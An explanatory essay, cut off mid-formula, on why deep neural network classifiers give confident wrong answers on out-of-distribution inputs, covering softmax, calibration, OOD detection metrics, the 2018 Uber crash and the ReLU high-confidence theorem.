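# Why deep networks fail silently on unfamiliar inputs, and why no robust way to detect it existed by the late 2010s

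## What does it mean for a network to fail silently?

A deep neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. One common kind, the classifier, sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or X-ray images into diagnoses. Developers supply many examples with the correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. Once in use, the network receives unlabelled inputs, some of which may look nothing like the examples.

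A network fails silently when its output is wrong or meaningless and carries no signal, such as low confidence, that anything is amiss. Crashes, error messages and answers marked as doubtful are also failures, but a person or another program can react to them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned that safety checks which rely on machine learning "may fail silently and unpredictably" on data unlike their training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) said that classifiers "often fail silently" when they give confident predictions that are badly wrong. Ten years later, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) starts from the same problem, in systems that automatically accept an image classifier's confident predictions, including the wrong ones.

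### From an input to a percentage

To a classifier an image is a grid of numbers. The network transforms these numbers through a series of layers, and the last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns the logits into percentages in two steps: it takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the sum of them all. For two classes with logits z₁ and z₂, the first class gets

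exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)).

Suppose the classes are cat and dog. If a photograph produces logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 1, so cat gets 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. If the logits are 10 and 0, the exponentials are about 22,026 and 1, and cat gets over 99.99%. Making the gap between the logits five times larger cuts dog's share from 12% to less than 0.005%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point to this fast-growing exponential as one source of high-confidence predictions, since a small increase in a logit can change the percentages a great deal.

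Because softmax divides by the sum, the percentages always add up to 100%, with nothing left over for "neither". If the cat-dog classifier is shown an airplane, cat and dog still share the full 100%, so one of them gets at least half. With ten classes, the top class gets at least 10%. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 0, 102 and 100, and −48 and −50 all give the first class 88%. If an airplane produced very low logits for both classes, that might have been a useful hint, but the percentages would not show it.

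Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, argued that unknown classes will appear when a recognition system is in use, so it makes no sense to force the probabilities of the known classes to sum to one. In their examples, a network with a thousand classes of everyday photographs labeled a picture of rocks as a baseball, and labeled a fish for which it had no class as a hammerhead shark.

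The arithmetic always produces an answer, but not necessarily a confident one. Logits of 0.1 and 0 would give the airplane a 52% probability of being a cat, which a user could take as a warning. But the probability is often high even when the input is unfamiliar. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a network for handwritten digits, its predicted digit had an average softmax probability of 91%, compared with 10% for an even split over the ten digits.

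### Confidence and calibration

The largest of the softmax percentages is the network's confidence in its prediction. Users tend to read it as the probability that the prediction is right. Whether they may do so depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level, or in symbols

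P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Researchers sort a network's test predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. If 200 predictions fall between 90% and 100%, with an average confidence of 96%, and 170 of them are correct, accuracy in that bin is 85% and the network is overconfident by 11 percentage points. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is the average of the sizes of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions.

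A network's calibration depends on the population of inputs. The probability in the formula is taken over one distribution of inputs and labels, and the correction methods that Guo and colleagues tested all assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. A network that is very well calibrated on scans from one hospital may be poorly calibrated on scans from the next, and nobody could tell this from the first hospital's figures.

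Confidence can also be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. Another classifier might report 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. If it errs often, it is badly calibrated, yet a cut-off between the two values would catch every mistake. For this reason, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, treat calibration and the ranking of predictions by confidence as separate tasks.

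### When the inputs come from somewhere else

A network's training examples come from some source, such as particular cameras, hospitals, or parts of the internet. The training distribution is that source treated as a probability distribution. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The source can change in many ways, but researchers mostly study two.

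In a covariate shift the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. A new camera, another hospital's scanner or a change from day to night are typical cases. Amodei and colleagues write this as p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), where x is the input, y is its label, p₀ is the training distribution and p* is the distribution in use. They add that nobody can test this assumption without labels from the new source, so a system that relies on it might fail silently.

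In a semantic shift, inputs come from classes for which the network has no label, so every answer it can give is wrong. One example is the airplane shown to the cat-dog classifier. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give another in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a selfie uploaded to a food classifier. The two shifts can occur separately or together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes and gives the example of a driving system, which may encounter a bicycle when it has no concept of bicycles, or only familiar objects but at night. Changes in how common each known class is and changes in what a label means are discussed less often. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists these as label shift and concept shift.

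Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs by how closely they resemble the training data, from near-OOD to far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. For a classifier of apes and bears, Jaeger and colleagues give a meerkat as a near case and a photographed house number as a far one. They find the word "near" misleading, because an ape of a breed missing from the training photographs is even closer to the training data, and most tests of OOD detection leave such images out.

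Researchers disagree about whether an input under covariate shift should count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection with image-and-text models, counts it as in-distribution because a classifier ought to be able to handle it. Yang and colleagues report that this narrower, semantic sense of OOD is the mainstream one, but they also describe OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". By that description, whether a shifted input is OOD depends on what the model is used for. A photo-sorting app should cope with a new camera, while a hospital might prefer its diagnostic network to reject any scan from a machine it was not trained on.

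### Three tasks that sound alike

Silent failures become rarer if a network predicts well on new data, if a detector flags the network's errors, or if a detector flags inputs from a source other than the training data's. Papers often state one of these aims and measure another. The ape-and-bear classifier shows how much the aims differ. The table uses "out-of-distribution" in its broad sense, which includes covariate shift.

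| Image | Network's answer | Could a better classifier get it right? | An error detector should | An OOD detector should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear of a familiar kind | Bear | It already does | Accept | Accept |
| Bear of a familiar kind, half hidden | Ape | Yes | Flag | Accept |
| Ape of a breed absent from training | Ape | It already does | Accept | Flag |
| Ape of a breed absent from training | Bear | Yes | Flag | Flag |
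| Meerkat | Bear | No, there is no right class | Flag | Flag |

A perfect OOD detector would miss the classifier's error on the half-hidden bear, because the image is an ordinary input. It would also flag the unfamiliar ape in the third row, which the classifier labels correctly. Jaeger and colleagues complain that in most work on OOD detection, researchers say their purpose is to detect classifier errors but then score methods on whether they can tell one dataset from another.

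Shin and Kim report that OOD detectors that examine a network's internal features are consistently worse than plain softmax confidence at finding the network's errors. It is also a mistake to treat uncertainty between classes as a sign of unfamiliarity. A blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog may be entirely in-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an airplane may get a confident label if it happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs.

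### How a detector works, and how researchers grade it

An OOD detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to accept the input or flag it, for instance by handing it to a person. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts an image that scores 0.95 and flags one that scores 0.7. Raising the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more ordinary ones.

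Each threshold strikes this balance differently, so researchers usually evaluate detectors with a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

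Suppose four ID images have confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and four OOD images have confidences of 0.97, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. They form sixteen pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID image at 0.99 scores higher than all four OOD images, those at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than three, and the one at 0.70 scores higher than two. The detector therefore orders twelve of the sixteen pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 75%.

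The other common measure, FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95%), fixes the threshold instead. If the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95 of 100 ID images, and the detector then also accepts 60 of 200 OOD images, FPR@95 is 30%. Lower is better, and a detector that scored inputs at random would get 95%.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the confidence baseline on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using crops from another photo collection as the unfamiliar images. AUROC was 95.3%, close to the perfect score of 100%, but FPR@95 was 34.7%, meaning the detector accepted about one in three unfamiliar images as familiar.

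The same results include a more extreme case, in which a network trained on the hundred-class version of the dataset was tested on random noise. The baseline reached an AUROC of 84.3% but still accepted 99.2% of the noise images at the 95% threshold, which is worse than the 95% that random scoring would accept. This can happen when the noise images get lower confidence than most photographs but higher confidence than the bottom 5% of them. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the photographs then accepts nearly all the noise too.

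Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs will flag about 500 ID inputs and at most 10 OOD ones. Almost all the flagged inputs will be false alarms, even if the detector's AUROC is excellent.

### Detection without examples of the unfamiliar

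If developers had labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, they could treat detection as an ordinary classification problem and train a network to tell the two apart. They can add an "other" class and fill it with things they have thought of, but, as Bendale and Boult observe, they cannot train on all possible unknown objects. Unsupervised detection therefore means building a detector with no labelled examples of the unfamiliar, even if every image used to train the underlying classifier had a label.

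In anomaly detection, an older field with much the same aim, "unsupervised" can also mean that nobody has cleaned the training data, so some abnormal examples may be mixed in (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Amodei and colleagues discuss "unsupervised risk estimation", which means estimating how often a model errs across a batch of unlabelled inputs from a new source, without having to identify the individual errors.

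Choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs requires only ID data, so this step can be strictly unsupervised. Other settings are less clear-cut. Liang and colleagues proposed a detector to improve on the baseline and chose two of its settings using 1,000 images held out from each unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on the rest of that dataset.

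## Why is silent failure treated as a danger of its own?

A wrong answer does less harm when it comes with a warning. Suppose two networks each read 1,000 medical scans and misdiagnose 50 of them. The first has low confidence on 40 of its errors, so doctors re-examine those scans and only 10 wrong diagnoses reach patients. The second has high confidence on every scan, so all 50 wrong diagnoses reach patients, even though it is as accurate as the first.

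Amodei and colleagues included this problem among five in their 2016 research agenda on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems. The other four were damaging side effects, rewards that a system can earn without doing its task, supervision that is impractical to give often, and dangerous exploration during learning. Amodei and colleagues thought it more productive to start from practical faults in current methods, which researchers could already study by experiment, than from the superintelligent machines that dominated much public discussion of AI accidents at the time.

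### How a change of surroundings becomes an accident

Developers can rely on a trained network only if the data it receives in use follow the same distribution as its training data. Amodei and colleagues call this condition difficult to check and rare in practice. When the distributions differ, accuracy may drop. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones. Its confidence often stays high, as some of these researchers had seen when training such systems, and any safeguard triggered by low confidence then fails to activate.

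In one medical example, a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. Even if the hospital has a doctor ready to check doubtful cases, the doctor never sees this one.

In their second example, nobody fills the doctor's role. An autonomous agent managing a power grid wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power, sends more, and overloads the grid. They note that systems that only make recommendations have relatively little potential for harm, whereas a system that controls an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct.

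A developer might add a separate check, such as a vision network that must confirm a route is clear before a robot moves. But that check is also a trained network, so in a building unlike any in the training data, it may fail along with the robot's planner and still report a clear route.

These three cases are hypothetical, and only the speech recogniser example is based on experience. In 2016, the argument was a reason to look for silent failures, but it offered little evidence of actual ones.

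Amodei and colleagues set two goals for a model given data from a new source. It should often perform well, and there should be a reliable signal when it performs badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. A model can meet the second goal even when it cannot meet the first. For example, a diagnostic network that cannot read any scans from a new machine can still reject all of them.

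### The open category problem

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, encountered the problem while building a classifier for freshwater insects. He recounts in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) that his group wanted to identify the mix of species in a stream because it shows which pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds, and the classifier reached an accuracy of about 90%. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. In 2011 the group estimated that a detector with its threshold set to equalize the two error rates would accept 20% of the novel items and reject 20% of the known insects. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until the group had dealt with this problem.

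He calls it the open category problem. Creighton's interview with him, *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (2018), describes the remedy he proposed. An OOD detector would check every object, and its alarm would trigger a safety action chosen in advance. A self-driving car, for example, might slow down and pull off the road.

The detector's threshold is hard to set without labelled examples of every "alien", Dietterich's word for an object from an unknown category. His team's method needs a large unlabelled sample from the place of use, such as objects recorded by cars on highways around the world, and an estimate of the share of aliens in it. Suppose the sample holds 10,000 objects, and 2% of them, or 200, are aliens. In the labelled training data, 5% of familiar objects score above a certain threshold, so about 490 of the sample's 9,800 familiar objects should too. If 680 objects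 in the sample score above it, the other 190 must be aliens, so the threshold catches 95% of the 200 aliens. To catch 99%, the team would lower the threshold.

If the sample contains fewer than 200 aliens, this calculation understates the share caught, and the team sets a stricter threshold than it needs. The method can therefore guarantee, with high probability, that it detects the target share as long as the estimate is not too low. The guarantee also requires a representative sample, so it does not cover a kind of object that first appears on the roads a year later. It applies only to missed aliens, so a threshold that satisfies it may still produce many false alarms.

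*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists anomaly detection under monitoring, apart from the work on making models robust, and compares its role to that of warning systems in nuclear power plants and air traffic control. The paper emphasises false alarms because operators who receive too many suffer from alarm fatigue, so a useful detector must catch most hazards while rarely raising false alarms. It also wants detectors to catch deliberate misuse, since people who misuse AI have a reason to try new methods, which are harder to recognise and block than familiar ones. Five years after the 2016 agenda, the paper reported that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise.

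### What should happen after the alarm?

Amodei and colleagues left open what a system should do once it detects an unfamiliar input. The natural response is to ask a person, but there may be no time in an emergency, and when the output is complex it may be unclear what to ask. Control engineers had methods for falling back on cautious actions, but Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that combined these with a detector. They also suggested that an agent could gather more information, for instance by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room.

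No single fallback is always safe. Dietterich told Creighton that removing energy from a system is generally a good idea, but a car that brakes hard because of unexpected snow may skid, or the car behind may hit it. The right action depends on the circumstances, which are unfamiliar when the fallback is needed.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, proposes a research agenda with two parts, detection and response. Plaut reasons that developers presumably would not deploy a system that had behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly later, the likely cause is a difference between the training and deployment environments. An agent should therefore detect unfamiliar or uncertain situations and act cautiously in them, by asking for help or taking a safe fallback action.

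Constant human supervision could also catch errors, but Plaut considers it too slow and expensive for large numbers of agents. An AI could supervise instead, but it could also fail on unfamiliar inputs. If agents ask for help only when they need it, one person could supervise many. Help may still arrive late, so the agent needs a safe way to wait. Plaut argues that developers should not deploy agents for high-stakes uses unless they can supervise them at least in part.

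An agent cannot rely on learning from its mistakes when they can't be undone. Suppose it must choose between two irreversible actions, one that leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and another that leads to a reward of 0 at every later step. Without other information the agent has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it finds out too late to correct the mistake. A mentor who demonstrates the right action removes the need to guess.

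Plaut and collaborators proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can ask a mentor for help can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. As the number of steps grows, its average shortfall and its rate of requests both approach zero. One assumption is that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, which Plaut calls unrealistic. The theorem shows what a cautious agent could achieve with a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, but not how to build one.

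The group also tested caution without a mentor, on twelve language models. The models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools, and another language model graded each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. When the prompt also told the models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. This is encouraging, but no comparison prompt urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the gain may come from the reminder to be careful.

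Safety engineers have a more formal reason to want an alarm. Before deployment, they often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. For a car, these might include certain roads, speeds and weather. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, points out that the argument no longer holds once the system leaves those conditions. Someone or something has to notice when this happens, and the review assigns that task to OOD detection.

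### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The following timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

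| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
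| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. It used the label "other" for unknown objects, which it treated as stationary and ignored as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

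The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because the company feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when this pause began. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this simpler system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

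The software failed silently for more than five seconds. Its labels and predictions were wrong, but it reported no fault and did not warn the operator. Plaut lists the crash among the real harms caused by systems that fail in changed conditions. But it is a poor example of a classifier being confident about an unfamiliar input, because the label kept changing and was "other" several times. Uber had not designed the software to slow the car or alert the operator in response to these signs of trouble.

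The situation was also not new to Uber. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the designers had not planned for such pedestrians. An OOD detector might have added another sign of trouble to those the software already had. The crash is better evidence for the second half of Plaut's agenda, the cautious response, and for the warning about false alarms, since Uber had delayed the braking because of them.

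### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to watch for?

Many failures in deployment involve no distribution shift. Plaut concedes that some faults were already present in training, where developers missed them because they were rare or accepted them as tolerable. Agents that each behave safely alone can also cause harm together. Plaut claims only that distribution shift is one useful way among several to look at safety failures.

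An alarm for unusual inputs can also fail to go off during a real shift, because the inputs may look the same as before while their relation to the correct answers changes (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*). Dietterich describes a failure that is hard to spot even afterwards. A car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way just in time. The car's data show that it kept its distance, so it records no problem.

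The opposite complaint is that many shifts do no harm. Sienicki and Sienicki write that "distributional difference alone does not establish failure", and they see no general rule that a larger difference brings a greater risk of catastrophe. The York review gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but a network's uncertainty often rises there, and a detector that reacts to every change would stop the robot needlessly. An ideal detector would ignore changes that do not matter to the task. The review still defends raising an alarm, because developers cannot guarantee safety in conditions that the safety case does not cover. On this view, an alarm means that the evidence for safety no longer applies, though the system may not be in danger.

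Plaut argues that building systems to cope with the unfamiliar is not always enough, because training data sometimes leave the right answer open. A human driver who sees a newspaper blow across the road keeps driving. But suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter, and one day there is a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are consistent with everything the robot has seen. The robot could not find out which is right by learning better from the same data, but it could by asking someone.

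The Uber case partly supports the objection. After the crash, the company changed its software to allow for pedestrians away from crosswalks, keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and remove the one-second pause. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new version and reported that the car would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Most of this improvement came from handling the situation correctly, without an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. But Uber made the changes after the crash had shown what was missing, and tested them on the same event. Amodei and colleagues had recommended training on many sources of data to help models cope with new ones, but they still considered it important to detect situations that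 the training data had not covered.

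## Why is a network confident about inputs unlike anything it was trained on?

A classifier's confidence often stays high on unfamiliar inputs, partly because of what training rewards and partly because of how the networks are built.

### Training shapes the output only where there are examples

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it does on the training examples. The usual loss for one example is −log(p), where p is the softmax probability of the correct class. At p = 50% the loss is 0.69, at 99% it is 0.01, and it would reach zero only at 100%. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps between the logits, even on examples the network already classifies correctly.

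By the end of training, a network is extremely confident about familiar inputs. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on stopping others from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median confidence above 99.999% for a CIFAR-10 classifier on its evaluation images. On three benchmarks, only 2.4% to 13.4% of inputs lay close to the boundary between two classes.

The loss does not cover inputs outside the training set, so the network's output on them is whatever the fitted function happens to give. Two networks could have the same loss and give opposite answers for an unfamiliar input such as an airplane, and training would not favour either. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) note in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that training does not necessarily constrain a network's output on such inputs.

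Suppose a simple classifier sorts plums from apples by weight alone. After training on ordinary fruit, its logit gap in favour of "apple" is (weight in grams − 100) / 10. At 130 grams the gap is 3, and the classifier is 95% confident that the fruit is an apple. A 5-kilogram watermelon produces a gap of 490, so the classifier's confidence that it is an apple is indistinguishable from 100%. No training example supports this confidence, which comes from extending a line fitted to much smaller fruit.

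Developers can add noise or unrelated images to the training set so that the loss covers some unfamiliar inputs. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes this strategy as widely adopted. The output remains unconstrained for inputs that resemble neither the original examples nor the added ones.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave an early demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly picks an image, alters it at random and feeds the result to a trained network. If the network gives the altered image a higher confidence for some class than any earlier image, the algorithm keeps it as the best image so far for that class. They had hoped recognizable pictures would emerge.

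On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the algorithm needed fewer than 50 generations to produce images for every digit that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked like static to a person. The same network misclassified only 0.94% of real digits.

A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When the algorithm altered pixels independently, the network's median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 classes reached 99%. A second version of the algorithm produced patterns with symmetry and repetition. The network's median confidence in these was 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs.

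Some of these patterns made some sense once a person knew the label. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many patterns repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned the overall structure of a fox should have been less confident about an image with many pairs of fox ears.

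One explanation is that a classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, but not p(x), how likely such an input is. It therefore divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, including the vast part that contains no training examples. The region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the area that starfish photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from the boundary with any other class, can get high confidence even if it is nothing like a starfish.

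Retraining gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues put the fooling images into an extra class, trained a new network, and ran the algorithm again to make new fooling images. For MNIST, these still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the retrained ImageNet network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable pictures, made with the same kind of pattern generator, to the fooling class. It had learned to recognize the generator's images, not unfamiliar images in general.

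A search of this kind finds the worst cases, so it cannot show how often they will occur. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) found that small networks could be confidently wrong without any search. A digit classifier given 10,000 images of random noise assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98% of cases, with an average confidence of 93% in those cases. It labelled 45% of these images as fives and none as eights. However, about two-thirds of the values in such noise fall outside the range of 0 to 1 used for pixels in real digit images. The noise was therefore unfamiliar in the size of its values as well as its content, and size matters a great deal.

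### Learning only what separates the classes

The loss also determines which features a network learns. To sort cats from dogs, it might need only the shape of the ears and the length of the snout. Training doesn't require it to learn features for wings, metal or sky, so it can respond to an airplane only with the features it has. If the tail fin produces much the same response as a pointed ear, the network will confidently classify the airplane as a cat.

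Li and colleagues tested a case like this by training ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. They used photographs of dogs as the out-of-distribution inputs. Their detector measured how far each image's values in the network's next-to-last layer lay from the clusters formed by the three training classes. Its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance.

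The features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because almost anything that separates cats from airplanes and trucks, such as fur or legs, also fits dogs. More photographs of the same three classes would not necessarily help, because a network can classify them all perfectly without any feature that distinguishes a dog from a cat.

The test is small, and dogs are unusually hard to detect as unfamiliar when a network has been trained to recognize cats. A network with more classes has to learn finer distinctions, so it may have features that happen to separate new classes from the ones it was trained on. But Li and colleagues found similar failures in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and they argue that no classifier trained only on its own classes can be expected to identify inputs that belong to none of them.

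### Why confidence can grow with distance

For ReLU networks, a large family, there is also a mathematical reason. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that scaling up almost any input eventually drives the network's confidence towards 100%.

The family consists of networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each sum. The ReLU then keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The theorem also covers leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, and the usual layers in image networks.

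The proof begins with the observation that such a network is piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay positive, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, and the whole network reduces to a single linear formula:

f(x) = Vx + a.

Here f(x) is the list of logits, V is a matrix with one row for each class, and a is a list of constants. V and a change when the input crosses a point where a unit switches on or off. These switching points divide the input space into regions with flat sides. There are finitely many regions because the network has finitely many units.

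Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight ray from the origin, the input whose values are all zero. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the ray can never leave a region and come back. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

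α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ),

where vₖ and vⱼ are the rows of V for the two classes. Let k be the class for which vₖ·x is largest. The first term is then positive and grows in proportion to α, while the second stays fixed. The gap between class k and every other class therefore grows without limit. The confidence is

1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over all other classes),

and it approaches 1 as the gaps grow.

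With two classes and no constant terms, a gap of 1 between the class scores gives a confidence of 73%. Multiplying the input by 5 raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. Multiplying the original input by 10 raises the confidence to over 99.99%, even though scaling adds no evidence for either class.

By the theorem, if no region's matrix V contains two identical rows, then for almost any x and any ε > 0 there is a factor α and a class k such that the softmax probability of k at αx is at least 1 − ε. "Almost any" excludes inputs for which two classes tie exactly. The condition on V rules out regions in which the gap between two logits is constant.

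A network with a single number as its input can illustrate both the rule and the exception. Suppose the logit gap between its two classes is

2 × ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

Between x = 1 and x = 3, the gap rises by 2 for each unit of x. Beyond 3 it rises by 1 per unit without limit, so it grows from 4 at x = 3 to 101 at x = 100. Below 1, both terms are zero, so the network's confidence stays at 50% however far x falls. Hein and colleagues consider such flat regions hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, but they leave open the question of how training could deliberately create them where they would be useful.

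Hein and colleagues also tested real networks by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, with 10,000 trials for each network. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100, and 28.1 for a set of photographed house numbers. Even networks they had trained to be unsure about noise eventually reached 99.9%, mostly at larger factors.

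Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so most of these scaled inputs are no longer images. This range also limits how far an image can be from the origin, so the theorem does not apply to images directly. Hein and colleagues therefore clipped the scaled values to the valid range. For each of the four networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. These images are valid but odd, with about seven in eight values at the maximum after scaling by 8.1 and clipping.

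A targeted search also found meaningless images within the valid pixel range that the networks classified with high confidence. On smoothed noise images, each of the four networks had an average confidence between 46% and 83%, which rose to practically 100% after a search that changed no pixel by more than 0.3. This is an experimental finding and does not follow from the theorem.

Other kinds of data have no such natural limits. With medical records in mind, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the result in *Know Your Limits* to the scaling of a single feature. Confidence again tends to 100%, provided that every logit in the last region changes with the feature and no two change at the same rate. A mix-up of units could scale a feature by mistake. A blood glucose of 5.5 millimoles per litre is about 99 milligrams per decilitre, so a network trained on the first unit and given the second would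 receive an input 18 times too large.

### Networks that respond to closeness

High confidence far from the data is not unavoidable for a classifier. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from how close an input is to stored examples. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, the logit for class k is

fₖ(x) = Σ wₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where the sum runs over the training examples xₗ, the numbers wₖₗ are learned weights, and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from every example all the terms shrink towards zero. The logits become equal, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K.

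Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

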